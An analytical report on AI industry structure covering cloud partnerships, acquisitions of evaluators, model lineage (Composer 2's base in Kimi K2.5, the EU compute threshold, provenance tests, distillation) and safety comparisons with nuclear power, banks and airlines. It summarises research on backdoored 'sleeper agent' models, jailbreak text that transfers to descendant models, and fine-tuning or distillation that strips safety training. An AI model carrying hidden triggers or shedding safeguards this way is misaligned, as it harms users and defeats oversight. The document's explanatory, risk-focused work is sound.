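Anthropic's two big cloud partners have less formal power. The FTC's *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025), a study by the agency's technology staff, cites public reports that Amazon had invested $8 billion and Google $2.55 billion, both in nonvoting shares. Anthropic's founders will control a majority of the votes on most matters anyway.

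The money also flows back to the investors as payment for cloud services. Anthropic had agreed to spend at least $3 billion on Google's cloud, more than Google had invested in it. It had also committed at least $4 billion to Amazon, not counting any extra spending tied to Amazon's second $4 billion investment. The FTC's staff call this circular spending and point out that it limits how much a cloud company can lose. One partner wrote in an internal document that if the developer failed, the partner could use the computers itself or rent them to someone else.

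For the study, the agency used its power to demand internal documents from all five companies. It found that a cloud company can influence a developer without having a vote. In at least one of the three partnerships studied (the third was Microsoft's with OpenAI), the cloud company's executives could advise the developer. At least one gave the cloud company advance notice of important decisions. The agreements also gave cloud companies access to sensitive technical and financial information, which could help them build competing models. The published version omits many of the names, so readers often can't tell which partnership has which term.

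In at least one partnership, a clause barred the developer from launching a new model on its own service before launching it on its partner's cloud, and from keeping a much better version for its own customers. A cautious developer might prefer to start with its own service, where it can watch how people use the model and withdraw it quickly, and this clause would make that harder. The clause could also delay a release until the partner was ready, which would incidentally give the developer more time for testing.

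The staff didn't say whether any of the companies had broken the law, and they used company information only up to September 2024. Two of the agency's five commissioners, Andrew Ferguson and Melissa Holyoak, dissented in part. Ferguson (2025) explained the dissent in *Concurring and Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson*, where he also emphasised AI's promise for innovation and growth.

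Britain's competition authority had already examined Amazon's and Google's stakes in Anthropic in 2024. It dropped the Amazon case because Anthropic's business in Britain was too small to give it jurisdiction, and it found that Google hadn't gained material influence over Anthropic.

Anthropic's need for computing power has grown enormously since these studies, and may now give its suppliers more influence than their shares do. Xinhua reports that in May 2026 Anthropic agreed to use Colossus 1, a supercomputer run by its rival xAI. Having several suppliers protects Anthropic from pressure by any one of them. A start-up with a single cloud contract would find it much harder to refuse its supplier's request to launch early.

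### A model inside someone else's product

Responsibility is harder to trace when a developer's model reaches the public through another company. Cursor, for example, became popular by offering models from Anthropic, OpenAI and others, and its maker, Anysphere, built Composer 2 on another developer's open-weight model. If an agent in Cursor deleted a customer's files, the customer would complain to Anysphere. But Anysphere might need the model developer's help to find out whether the model or Cursor's instructions caused the deletion.

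Microsoft and OpenAI once handled this problem through a joint Deployment Safety Board, set up in 2021, which Microsoft (2023) described in a statement for the UK's AI safety summit. The companies agreed on capability thresholds, and a model that crossed one needed a review before its first release or its use in a product. Staff at both companies recorded in detail the risks they had found and how they had dealt with them. Microsoft then did a second review of its own product, since the same model can be riskier in one product than in another.

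In principle, having both companies review the model provides redundancy, and the second set of reviewers works for a company with its own reputation to protect. This only works if neither company can skip its review.

Madhyamam's *India was first GPT-4 test market without users knowing, report claims* relays a New Yorker investigation which found that Microsoft skipped the joint board's clearance. In 2022 Microsoft reportedly tested GPT-4 on users of its Bing search engine in India, although OpenAI, the smaller company, had advised against the test.

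OpenAI's own leaders have faced a similar accusation. Mira Murati, its former chief technology officer, testified in 2026 that Altman had wrongly told her the company's lawyers had cleared a model to bypass a safety board (Harrison Dupré, 2026, *Under Threat of Perjury, OpenAI’s Former CTO Is Admitting Some Very Interesting*). Murati now runs a competing company, but she testified under oath. If both accounts are right, people at each company bypassed a review that was meant to bind them.

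The terms Microsoft published in April 2026 don't mention the joint board or any other safety review. The companies may still review models together under a separate agreement, but a customer can't tell from the published terms who has to approve a model before it appears on Microsoft's cloud.

A large intermediary can still make other developers' models safer. Meta released Llama 2 with open weights, so someone who downloaded it could run it without a content filter. By 2023 Microsoft had turned on its own filter by default for the Llama 2 models it hosted, which gave its customers a safeguard they might never have built themselves.

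### Start-ups whose founders leave

A deal to license a start-up's technology and hire its staff can separate a model from the people who know how to repair it. In March 2024 Microsoft hired most of the staff of Inflection, the start-up behind the chatbot Pi, including its co-founder Mustafa Suleyman, and licensed its technology. The UK's Competition and Markets Authority treated this as a merger even though Microsoft hadn't bought the company, then cleared it because it saw little threat to competition. Inflection kept Pi running under new managers, who shifted the business towards corporate customers.

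Google made a similar deal in August 2024 with Character.AI, whose chatbots play fictional characters. It reportedly paid $2.7 billion for a licence and hired back the two founders, Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, along with some of their researchers. Character.AI kept its product and most of its staff, and planned to rely more on models from other developers. That may have been sensible after its best model builders left, but it also meant that the company would depend on outsiders for part of any future repair.

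In October 2024 a mother in Florida sued Character.AI, its founders and Google over the death by suicide of her 14-year-old son, who had spent months talking to the company's chatbots. Google said it was a separate company and had not designed or managed the product. In May 2025 a federal judge allowed claims against Google to proceed, including one that it had supplied a component of the product. The boy had died before the licensing deal, so the case against Google depended largely on its earlier connections with the founders and their technology. In January 2026 the companies agreed to settle this case and several others, which left Google's liability undecided.

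In July 2025 Google paid a reported $2.4 billion to license the technology of Windsurf, a coding start-up, and hire its chief executive and some of its researchers. Within days Cognition, another coding company, bought the rest of the business, including the product and the remaining staff. Customers again had one company that was clearly responsible for Windsurf and its models, though some of the people who had led the work were now at Google.

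In all three cases, the start-up or its new owner still had to maintain the product, but that duty didn't guarantee the ability to do so. If the licensee discovers a dangerous flaw in its copy of the technology, the people left at the start-up may not hear of it unless the contract requires the licensee to tell them. A large buyer could reduce this danger cheaply by promising to share such discoveries and lend engineers for repairs. At an assumed $1 million per engineer per year, $2.7 billion would pay a team of 20 for 135 years.

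### Developers that buy their testers

Some purchases affect oversight of the whole industry. Scale AI supplied training data to many developers and ranked their models using private test questions. In early 2025, the US government's AI testing institute chose Scale as an outside evaluator. That June, Meta paid about $14.3 billion for a 49% non-voting stake in Scale and hired its chief executive, Alexandr Wang, to lead Meta's AI work. Google and OpenAI then moved to cut back or end their work with Scale.

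Even if Scale kept scoring every model honestly, a developer that fears its rival will learn about an unreleased model has a good reason not to submit it, so the evaluator can still lose much of its usefulness. Anthropic's rule bars its evaluators from owning shares in the company they examine, but it wouldn't cover this case, where the company owns shares in the evaluator.

OpenAI's purchase of Promptfoo, announced in March 2026, raises less concern. Promptfoo makes a tool that companies use to attack their own AI applications and find weaknesses. OpenAI planned to build the tool into its products for businesses, which should lead more customers to test what they build. Promptfoo's staff may now be slower to write tests that make OpenAI's models look bad, and the missing tests would be hard to notice. But OpenAI said the tool would remain open source, so competitors can inspect it, add missing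 tests or maintain their own version, which they can't do with Scale's private questions.

Only very large companies can spend $14.3 billion on a supplier, but evaluators are often small enough that many developers could afford to buy one. A nonprofit such as METR has no shares to sell, but a developer can still hire its staff one at a time. Anthropic made a job offer to one member of the METR team that was assessing it.

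### Buyers that bring stricter security

A large buyer can also clean up a careless company. The best-documented case comes from outside AI and involves an established company. In 2016 Yahoo disclosed two huge thefts of user data while Verizon, the American telecoms company, was buying its internet business. Verizon negotiated $350 million off the price. After the purchase closed in 2017, Verizon found and disclosed that one of the thefts had affected all three billion Yahoo accounts, three times as many as Yahoo had reported.

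Verizon later promised to spend $306 million on information security between 2019 and 2022, five times what Yahoo had spent between 2013 and 2016, and to employ four times as many security staff. It made that promise to settle a lawsuit by users, so the buyer's size and the users' ability to sue both contributed.

Verizon also had a reason to look hard for problems, because it was spending its shareholders' money on somebody else's company. Musk, by contrast, ran both SpaceX and xAI. According to TaxProf Blog, the companies agreed to the deal without consulting all their investors, and no investment bank gave an opinion on whether the price was fair. An independent buyer might have asked for a discount because of Grok's record, or made the purchase conditional on a proper safety team.

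## Model lineage: knowing which model a system was built from

Model lineage is the record of which earlier models a model was derived from, and how. Many developers now start from another company's model, so a flaw in a product can come from a company the product's customers don't know is involved. A company that buys an AI developer, as SpaceX did with the maker of the coding tool Cursor, also takes on whatever that developer's models have inherited from earlier ones.

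There are four main ways to derive one model from another:

- Further training starts with the parent's parameters and adjusts them using new data. It ranges from a few minutes of fine-tuning for one task to months of extra training.
- Merging combines the parameters of two or more models, for example by averaging them.
- Compression makes a model cheaper to run, for example by storing each parameter less precisely.
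- Distillation trains a model on the outputs of another, usually stronger, model. The child learns to copy the parent's behaviour without receiving its parameters.

A start-up might merge two fine-tuned versions of an open-weight model, train the result on answers from a stronger model and then compress it. Customers would see only one model name, even though the system was derived from at least four other models.

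### What a model can inherit

Attackers can write text that bypasses a model's safety training. *Reconstructing LLM Lineage Trees via Fine-Tuning Path Inference* (Ogawa, Yamabe and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence that text developed against a base model works better on that model's descendants than text developed against unrelated models. An attacker could therefore develop the text on an open-weight model and then use it against a commercial descendant whose parameters are secret.

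Hidden behaviour can survive further training too. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues trained models to write secure code when told the year was 2023, but to insert flaws when told it was 2024. Standard safety training didn't reliably remove the behaviour. A developer that unknowingly built on such a model could do its own safety training and still sell a product with the hidden behaviour. Knowing the parent model helps because, as Ogawa and colleagues note, one method of detecting planted behaviour works less well without the base model's parameters.

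Distillation can pass on traits that nobody can see in the training data. In *Subliminal Learning* (2025), Cloud, Le and colleagues gave a model a preference for owls and had it produce lists of numbers. A second model trained on those numbers also came to prefer owls. The effect generally disappeared when the two models were built from different base models, so a developer would need to know the lineage of both to judge the risk.

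The parent model's good qualities are less certain to carry over to a model built from it. Qi and colleagues found in 2023 that fine-tuning OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo on just ten harmful examples, for less than 20 cents, removed much of its safety training. A developer therefore can't rely on the parent's test results, even if it changed the model only slightly.

When someone finds a serious flaw in a parent model, the developers of models built from it need to know. Carmakers can recall a faulty part because they know which cars contain it, but there is often no similar record for AI. In 2023, researchers found 1,008 instances of child sexual abuse material in LAION-5B, a dataset used to train the image generator Stable Diffusion. According to *The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems* (Cesarano and Monperrus, 2026), nobody could list all the image generators derived from it.

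### Composer 2's unnamed parent

On March 19, 2026, Cursor announced Composer 2 as its own new coding model. Cursor didn't mention that it had built Composer 2 from Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI.

A developer known as Fynn identified the parent model within hours, according to VentureBeat. Fynn routed Cursor's traffic through a program that could read it and found a model identifier containing "kimi-k2p5-rl". Cursor had blocked this kind of interception for its previous model and soon blocked it again. The Decoder's *Cursor quietly built its new coding model* (2026) instead credits Moonshot's employees with the discovery. In both accounts, customers learned about the parent model because people outside Cursor investigated.

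Cursor's co-founder Aman Sanger admitted that "it was a miss to not mention the Kimi base" in the announcement. In a statement reproduced by Willison (2026), Moonshot congratulated Cursor and said the company had used Kimi K2.5 through Fireworks AI, a hosting company, under an authorised commercial partnership.

VentureBeat suggests that Cursor had commercial reasons not to disclose that Composer 2 was built from Kimi K2.5, a Chinese model. Investors valued Cursor at nearly $30 billion partly because they saw it as a research company, and some customers worry about relying on Chinese technology. But even customers who don't mind using a Chinese model would need to know which one Composer 2 was built from, so they could check whether a newly discovered flaw in Kimi K2.5 also affected Composer 2.

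Cursor has since been more open. Its *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) names Kimi K2.5 as the base model and explains that the company chose it for its coding knowledge, other technical abilities and efficiency. Cursor then used mostly code to continue the model's pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from very large amounts of data. Finally, it trained the model with reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results.

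The report also gives a harmless example of why a child model needs its own tests. During reinforcement learning, the model sometimes began leaving long passages of reasoning in code comments, or using only the terminal. Cursor watched for such habits and added rewards to discourage them. Tests of Kimi K2.5 couldn't have shown what habits Cursor's training would produce.

Fireworks was in a good position to know which of its customers had built on Kimi K2.5. If Moonshot had discovered a dangerous flaw, Fireworks could have warned them all, including Cursor. Hosting companies could do this for many open-weight models, but they can't warn people who download a model and train it on their own computers.

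### The European Union's one-third rule

The EU's AI Act imposes duties on the provider of a general-purpose AI model, usually the company that develops it and puts it on the market. In guidelines on the Act, the European Commission (2025) explains when a company that modifies another's model becomes the provider of the new version. Its main test is whether the modification took more than a third of the computing power used to train the original.

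Cursor's Lee Robinson said that about a quarter of the compute used to train Composer 2 went into its base model, Kimi K2.5. By that estimate, Cursor's own training used about three times as much compute as the base model's. The threshold for becoming the provider is a third of the base model's training compute. Cursor used about nine times that amount, so it counts as the provider if Composer 2 is a general-purpose model on the EU market.

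Press reports differ on what the quarter refers to. VentureBeat describes it as a quarter of the total computing, eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot’s Kimi Tech* (2026) as a quarter of the computing behind the final model, and The Decoder as a quarter of the pretraining. If The Decoder is right, Cursor's pretraining took three times as much computing as Moonshot's, not counting Cursor's reinforcement learning. Cursor would then fall below the threshold only if Moonshot had spent at least eight times as much computing on later stages of training as on pretraining, which is very unlikely.

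The figure comes from Cursor, which had a reason to emphasise its own work. But a company passes the threshold once its training makes up more than a quarter of the total. Cursor put its share at three-quarters, so the result would change only if Cursor had overstated its share at least threefold. Cursor's *Composer* page puts the share for the next version, Composer 2.5, even higher, at 85%. Measured relative to the original model's training, that is about 17 times the threshold.

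If a company doesn't know how much computing went into the original model and can't estimate it, the Commission uses a fixed threshold. That threshold depends on whether the original model poses what the Act calls systemic risk, which the law presumes of any model that took more than 10^25 calculations to train.

| What the modifier knows about the original | Calculations that make the modifier a provider |
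|---|---|
| Its training computing | More than a third of that amount |
| Only that it poses systemic risk | More than about 3.3 × 10^24 |
| Only that it doesn't pose systemic risk | More than about 3.3 × 10^22 |

A new provider usually has to document only its own changes and the data it used. If the original model posed systemic risk, the new provider must also notify the Commission and take on the extra duties for such models, including assessing and reducing serious risks.

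The developer of a derived model can also have heavier duties than the developer of the original. Kimi K2.5 uses 32 billion parameters at a time, and Moonshot has reported training it on roughly 30 trillion tokens, the small pieces into which developers divide text and images. A standard rule of thumb is to multiply these two numbers together and then by six, which gives about 6 × 10^24 calculations, below the systemic-risk threshold. If Cursor added three times as many calculations, the total for Composer 2 would be about 2.3 × 10^25, well above the threshold.

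Cursor might argue that Composer 2 isn't a general-purpose model. Sanger said it couldn't help with taxes or write poems. The European Commission's *General FAQ* allows exceptions for models that lack significant generality, but says each case needs its own assessment. The guidelines aren't legally binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means.

More importantly, computing power is a poor measure of how much a modification affects safety. Fine-tuning on ten harmful examples takes far less than a third of the computing power used to train the original model, yet it can remove important safeguards. The Commission is ultimately concerned with whether a modification significantly changes a model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk, and it calls the one-third threshold only "indicative". It could therefore treat a small but dangerous change differently. But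 a company that checked only how much computing power it used would conclude that it had no new duties.

Even a company that clearly counts as the provider might not have to tell the public which model it started from. It must give technical documentation to the EU's AI Office on request, and information to companies that build its model into their own products. Neither duty would necessarily have required Cursor to name Kimi in its announcement.

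### Testing lineage from outside

When a developer doesn't say which model another was built from, outsiders can look for similarities between the two. *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models* (Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena, 2025) describes a test that needs only the models' answers. The test gives two models the same random pieces of text and counts how often they choose the same next token.

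Unrelated models sometimes agree too, so the test also compares the suspected child with several models that aren't its parents. Suppose the child matches the suspected parent on 600 of 1,000 prompts and the most similar unrelated model on 450. If statistical tests show that chance is unlikely to explain the gap, the investigator has good evidence that the child and the suspected parent are related.

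Nikolić and colleagues tried this on more than 600 models. Between 90% and 95% of the pairs the test identified as related really were, and it found 80% to 90% of all related pairs. These are strong results for a method that needs no help from the developer.

The study's results might not hold for a model like Composer 2. The models in the study had at most 4 billion parameters, while Kimi K2.5 has about 1 trillion. The researchers also warn that the test can miss a child model after heavy further training, and Cursor did three times as much training as Moonshot. A developer could also disguise the similarities. Cursor adds its own instructions to each user's request, which would make a clean comparison harder.

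False matches become a bigger problem in a wide search. If a test wrongly matched 1% of unrelated pairs, a regulator that compared one suspicious model with 1,000 possible parents could expect about ten false matches. The regulator would need other evidence before ordering anyone to withdraw a product.

Similar answers also don't show which model came first. Ogawa and colleagues try to work this out from the traces fine-tuning leaves. Suppose model A is a base model fine-tuned on legal questions, and model B is A fine-tuned again on medical questions. Both will usually give higher probabilities than the base model to the correct answers in the legal training data, but only B will do so for the medical data. This suggests that B descends from A.

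Their method, published in November 2026, scores every possible parent-child pair in this way and finds the family tree with the highest total score. The researchers tested it on 25 small trees. With the original fine-tuning examples, it identified the right parent 74% of the time, compared with about 17% for random guesses in a tree of seven models. If errors were independent, it would trace three generations correctly about 41% of the time.

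The method also needs much more information than a customer usually has. The investigator must know every task used for fine-tuning and have every model in the tree. The developer's service must report the probability of each token, and many commercial products don't. The method doesn't cover merged models because they have more than one parent.

*Attesting Model Lineage by Consisted Knowledge Evolution with Fine-Tuning Trajectory* (Shang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a third approach, which courts could use. It requires the parameters of both models, which a trusted authority would obtain through legal proceedings. The authority builds a third model from the difference between the two sets of parameters. If one model (the child) was built from the other (the parent), the knowledge the child kept and the changes shown by the third model should together account for the parent's knowledge.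 The method can also expose a company that falsely claims to have made the parent of a successful model.

| Method | What the investigator needs | What it can show |
|---|---|---|
| Nikolić and colleagues | Answers from both models and from several unrelated ones | Whether two models are related |
| Ogawa and colleagues | Token probabilities, the fine-tuning tasks and every model in the family | Which model is the parent of which |
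| Shang and colleagues | The parameters of both models and evidence from the parent's owner | Whether one model is a fine-tuned version of the other |

### Signed records and how people trace models now

Good records would make most of this investigation unnecessary. Software companies already use signed records, called attestations, that list the files and steps used to build a program. The signature shows who made the record and whether anyone has altered it since. A similar record for an AI model could list the models it was built from.

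Cesarano and Monperrus argue that the existing systems, SLSA and in-toto, can't represent AI lineage properly because a model may have several parents from different companies and training involves random steps. An inspector can sometimes rebuild ordinary software and check that the result is identical, but repeating a training run doesn't produce exactly the same parameters. A signature therefore can't prove that a developer made the model the way its record describes.

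Signed records would still be useful. A developer could leave a parent model out of an announcement and later call it an oversight, but a false statement in a signed record would be harder to excuse. If a developer had a good reason to keep a parent confidential, it could file the record with a regulator, which would contact the developer if someone found a flaw in that parent.

*When Model Release Meets Model Reuse* (Ajibode, Ben Sghaier and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 50 people who publish models on Hugging Face and 95 who use such models in their own software. Only 28% of the publishers and 31% of the users had traced a model's lineage beyond its immediate parent. Many respondents said that the information was scattered across several websites, or that the model's creators hadn't documented the base model.

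Most respondents who check a model's parent rely on what its publisher has written. Only 24% of publishers and 15% of users said they check by inspecting the parameters or doing a manual audit. When respondents suspect a flaw in a parent, they mostly test how their own model behaves. This can catch a known flaw that is easy to trigger, but would probably miss hidden behaviour that appears only in special circumstances.

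Time pressure was a more common reason for poor records than secrecy. Nearly two-thirds of publishers said it often or always kept them from documenting a model fully, compared with about 13% for competitive concerns. Fewer than one in ten people invited to take the survey responded, and those who cared about documentation may have been more likely to reply, so the true rate of tracing could be even lower.

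### The dispute over distillation

Distillation is harder to trace than further training because the new model doesn't start with the original model's parameters. On September 8, 2026, three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of "industrial-scale" distillation of American models, as The Next Web reported in *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* (2026).

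Reuters' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (2026) reports that Chinese officials had defended distillation as a standard technique in talks that July. Developers everywhere do use distillation, often to make small versions of their own models, and it isn't illegal in itself. But OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms restrict customers from using their models' outputs to build competing models, so the dispute is mainly about permission and scale.

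Nobody outside these companies can say how much distillation has helped. An unnamed US official told Reuters that the US government considers it the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap with American ones. Two people familiar with Chinese developers called distillation one factor among several.

The best evidence of distillation is probably in the American companies' records, which show who sent their models large numbers of similar questions. Outsiders can compare the models' answers, but similar answers are weak evidence. The internet contains a lot of text written by ChatGPT and Claude, so a new model can come to resemble them by training on ordinary web pages.

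If Moonshot did distil American models to make Kimi K2.5, then Composer 2, which was built from Kimi K2.5, also derives partly from those American models. A signed record that named only Kimi K2.5 would be accurate but would leave them out.

Distillation also limits how far a large developer's safety work can spread. A company that distils a model chooses which answers to copy, so it can leave out the refusals. The new model may then have much of the parent's ability but few of its safeguards.

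The Commission's method of counting computing power widens this gap. Suppose a parent model took 10^26 calculations to train, and a distilled child took 10^24. The child's total includes the computing used to generate private training data for it, but not the computing used to train the parent. The child could therefore stay below the systemic-risk threshold even if it had learned many of the parent's dangerous abilities. The Commission can still designate such a model as a systemic risk because of its capabilities, but it would first have to notice the model.

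### Better records, but more models

A large developer can pay people to maintain a central register of its models, which should ease the time pressure that survey respondents described. Most of the publishers in the survey released no more than five models a year, so their poor documentation is weak evidence about record-keeping at OpenAI or Google.

A large developer can also avoid inheriting another company's flaws by training its own base model. Cursor is now working with SpaceXAI to train a larger model from scratch with ten times as much computing, so it won't depend on Moonshot for the base. But outsiders can download Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 and examine it for flaws that Composer 2 may have inherited. They might not be able to do the same for the new model if SpaceXAI keeps its base private.

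Responsibility can also be clearer inside one large company. The Commission treats everything a provider develops from one main pretraining run as the same model, and the provider must keep that model's documentation up to date. A large developer that makes 20 versions of its own model is therefore responsible for all of them. If 20 start-ups lightly fine-tuned that model instead, they would probably each stay below the one-third threshold, so none would become the provider of its version.

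However, a single name can cover many versions. Cursor has described using feedback from real users to release an improved version of Composer several times a day. Three releases a day would be more than 1,000 versions in a year. A customer might learn little about the model in December from a safety test done in January, even if the model's name hadn't changed.

Large developers also have commercial reasons not to publish their models' lineage, which can reveal their training methods. An outsider who finds a flaw in one model may not be able to tell which of the company's other products share it. The company may know, but only if its teams have recorded every merge, compression and round of training.

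A regulator could test a developer's lineage records without making them public. It could name one model and give the developer 24 hours to list every model and product descended from it. A start-up with three models could probably answer from memory, while a large developer would need a complete register.

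## What nuclear power, banking and aviation show about size and safety

Nuclear operators and airlines have had to keep detailed equipment records for decades, and the law also requires them to report what goes wrong. Researchers can therefore compare many companies over many years, using records that outside inspectors check. They cannot yet do this for AI, because there are only a handful of leading developers, and these developers replace their best models every few months.

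Evidence from older industries can help test some reasons for thinking that size matters, though it can't show whether a large AI developer is safe. A company with many similar plants might learn from each of them, or its managers might lose track of a business that has become too complicated. Richer companies might spend more on maintenance, and regulators might come to rely on the companies they inspect.

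### Reactors under one owner

Until the late 1990s, regulated utilities owned all of America's nuclear power reactors, and few had more than one or two. Many states then opened their electricity markets to competition, and between 1999 and 2007 independent power companies bought 48 of the 103 reactors. By 2012, the three largest companies controlled a third of the country's nuclear capacity. In *Deregulation, Consolidation, and Efficiency*, Davis and Wolfram (2012) linked deregulation and consolidation to a 10% rise in operating performance, mainly because reactors spent less time shut down.

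After the sales, however, the new owners not only had more reactors but also kept the profit from running them well, about $120,000 for each extra hour of operation at a typical two-reactor plant. A utility could usually charge customers for its costs even if its reactors performed badly.

In an earlier draft from 2011, Davis and Wolfram try to separate these effects by comparing how each reactor's monthly output changed between 1970 and 2009 at the reactors that utilities sold and at those they kept. Each additional reactor under the same operator was associated with a rise in output of 0.48 percentage points of design capacity. The average reactor had fewer than three sister reactors before the sales and more than six by 2009, so consolidation would explain only one or two points of a gain of about ten. The effect wasn't statistically significant in the main analysis, but it was significant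 among the reactors that utilities had kept.

The draft also describes how a large operator can share expertise. At FirstEnergy, which had acquired three nuclear plants, staff held a call at 7:30 every morning to discuss potential problems, and managers travelled between plants. A company with many reactors can also keep permanent specialists for refuelling, which each reactor needs only about every 18 months.

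AI developers may find it harder to share lessons in this way, because models change more from one version to the next than a reactor does in ten years. Engineers had studied these reactors for decades, while OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra two months after GPT-6 Astra. Versions built from the same base model may share flaws, but new training can produce behaviors that the base model never had, as it did with Cursor's Composer 2.

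AI developers can expect little similar benefit if the nuclear companies were mainly sharing detailed knowledge of one design. They can expect more if the companies were sharing general good practice, since a reliable way to isolate a test or monitor an agent should still be useful with the next model. Davis and Wolfram found that sister reactors of the same type, or from the same manufacturer, helped no more than other sister reactors. This suggests that general practice mattered most, but the estimates were too imprecise to be sure. To benefit, a developer's teams would also have to pass on what they know, which OpenAI's failed to do before the Hugging Face break-in.

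Companies can also share lessons without having the same owner. After the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979, the American nuclear industry set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which reviews its members' plants and circulates what it learns. Small utilities therefore already had access to some of the large ones' expertise, which may be one reason consolidation added so little.

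Similar plants can share faults as well as lessons. In late 2021 EDF, which runs all of France's nuclear power plants, found cracks in the pipes of one reactor and had to shut others of similar design for inspection. The inspections and repairs helped cut France's nuclear output in 2022 to its lowest level in more than 30 years. An AI developer that builds all its products on one model runs the same risk.

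### Whether the sold reactors became less safe

A reactor can run for more hours either because its owner maintains it well or because its owner puts off repairs. To test which was happening, Hausman (2014), in *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety*, compared the safety records of sold reactors with those of reactors that utilities had kept. After the sales, the sold reactors had fewer unplanned power changes, fires and serious enforcement actions, and their workers received less radiation. Hausman suggests that owners had a strong reason to avoid accidents, because in a long shutdown they would lose profits as well as pay for repairs.

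These events are rare, so the estimates are uncertain. In Davis and Wolfram's draft, reactors averaged 0.73 emergency shutdowns a year between 1999 and 2009. At that rate, 48 reactors would have about 35 a year. The sales were associated in the draft with a 30% fall, or roughly ten fewer shutdowns a year, but the estimate narrowly missed the usual standard for statistical significance.

Lei and Tsai (2019), in *Market deregulation and nuclear safety*, re-examined the evidence on emergency shutdowns. After correcting what they considered errors in the data and methods, they found a much smaller effect, which was no longer significant if they left out 2008 and 2009. Hausman defended the original work in a comment published the same year. The two sides disagree about whether safety improved, but neither found that the sales had made the reactors more dangerous.

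This is mainly evidence about profit incentives, since the buyers' incentives changed along with their size. It applies to AI only if a failure stops a developer from earning money. A reactor with a serious fault has to shut down, and Hausman stresses that the result depends on a strict regulator that can close unsafe plants. OpenAI paused some of its training after the Hugging Face break-in but kept selling its existing models. An AI developer therefore has less to lose from a failure than a reactor's owner does, unless its customers leave or a government can take the model offline.

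The quality of inspection also varies. Amore, Le Coq and Schwenen (2025) found in *Regulation, Compliance, and Proximity* that America's nuclear regulator tends to send less experienced inspectors to plants far from its regional offices. Doubling an inspector's experience raised a plant's scores for emergency training by 0.3 percentage points. That change is small, but the researchers estimate it would prevent about $1.2 billion a year in lost revenue across the industry.

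None of these studies measures the risk of a catastrophe. Hausman has to assume that plants with fewer small incidents are also less likely to have a disaster. The 2011 Fukushima accident is a reason for caution about large operators. The plant belonged to TEPCO, Japan's largest utility, and a commission appointed by parliament blamed collusion between the company, the government and the regulators. Tohoku Electric, a smaller utility, had built its Onagawa plant on higher ground, and that plant survived a tsunami of roughly similar height. Two plants are too few to show that small utilities are safer, but TEPCO's size and long experience evidently weren't enough to prevent the accident.

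### Losses at the largest banks

Operational losses are money that banks lose through failed processes, staff misconduct, broken systems or outside events such as fraud. Curti, Frame and Mihov (2020), in *Are the Largest Banking Organizations Operationally More Risky?*, studied 299,673 such losses at 38 large American banks between 2001 and 2016. The data came from confidential reports to the Federal Reserve, so they include many losses that newspapers never reported.

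A bank with 1% more assets had 1.2% more operational losses. If that relationship holds across larger differences in size, a bank ten times as large loses about 16 times as much (10^1.2), or 58% more per dollar of assets.

Breaches of duty to clients, faulty products and improper business practices made up 79.6% of all losses, or $213.9 billion, and this category accounts for most of the link between bank size and losses. Losses from system failures also rose with size, but they were only 0.5% of the total. Losses from fraud, workplace problems, property damage and transaction processing errors had no significant link with size.

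The difference between banks and reactors may arise because a broken reactor stops earning at once, while a bank that mistreats its customers can profit until somebody catches it. Wells Fargo's staff opened millions of accounts without customers' permission. In 2018 the Federal Reserve barred the bank from growing beyond its 2017 size until it improved its controls, and lifted the limit in 2025.

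AI developers could have both kinds of failure. An agent that deletes a customer's files is bad for business almost immediately, but a chatbot that flatters its users or encourages their delusions might keep them coming back. If the comparison with banks holds, a large developer is most likely to do worse than a small one on the second kind of failure, though no study has tested this for AI.

Curti and colleagues offer two explanations for their result. Large banks may be too complicated to manage well, or they may take more risks because they expect the government to rescue them. Banks lost more per dollar of assets when they had more subsidiaries, were active in more industries, or were more closely tied to the rest of the financial system. But the largest banks tend to have all three traits, and the researchers tested each trait in place of size instead of comparing equally large banks.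 They therefore can't say whether a simpler bank of the same size would have lost less.

They also found that problems were harder to eradicate at the largest banks, where high past losses tended to be followed by more losses. At the smaller banks in the sample, high past losses were generally followed by fewer. This is the closest any of these studies comes to measuring whether an organisation becomes harder to correct as it grows.

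The evidence is limited because every bank in the sample had at least $50 billion in assets, so the study compares large banks only with even larger ones. The losses it counts include fines and settlements, and prosecutors may pursue the biggest banks harder. Some losses also came from companies that a bank had bought. JPMorgan Chase paid more than $13 billion over risky mortgages, many of which Bear Stearns and Washington Mutual had sold before JPMorgan acquired the two companies.

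Among AI developers, complexity is a greater concern at Google or SpaceX, which run many businesses, than at Anthropic, which has one. Anthropic's problem may be how fast it is growing. Frame, McLemore and Mihov found in *Haste Makes Waste* that banks that grew faster had higher operational losses per dollar of assets and more extreme losses, and evidence from mergers supported this. But Anthropic's quarterly revenue grew twelvefold in a year, which is much faster than large banks grow, so the size of the effect in banks can't be applied to Anthropic.

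### Airline profits and accidents

*Profitability and Product Quality* (Rose, 1990) compared the finances of 35 large American airlines with their accidents and lesser incidents from 1957 to 1986. Lower profits were associated with more of both, particularly among the smaller airlines. This fits the idea that a company short of money cuts back on maintenance and training, and that a large one has more reserves to draw on in a bad year.

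A later study of 133 American airlines from 1990 to 2007 found a more complicated pattern. Airlines were safest when their profits were far above or far below their goal, according to BYU, where the study's author, Peter Madsen, worked. Each 10% deviation from the goal was associated with a 7% lower chance of an accident. Managers close to a target may be the most tempted to cut safety spending slightly to reach it, while those far from it have less to gain from small savings.

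A developer becomes safer as its finances improve if Rose is right, but if Madsen is right, it may be most dangerous when it is just short of a target that matters to investors. Anthropic's move from an operating profit to an operating loss just before selling shares is weak evidence that it is close to such a target, because the airline study measured each company against its own recent results, and Anthropic's have changed too quickly for that comparison to mean much.

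Airlines also differ from AI developers in what they spend safety money on. They fly aircraft that other companies designed, and regulators require a minimum of maintenance. The airlines in Rose's study were choosing how far to exceed that minimum for machines whose weaknesses were fairly well known. The nearest equivalent in AI is a company that runs another company's model and has to keep its monitoring and security up to date. A frontier developer also has to discover what can go wrong with a new design, which routine maintenance would not reveal.

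### Boeing and its regulator

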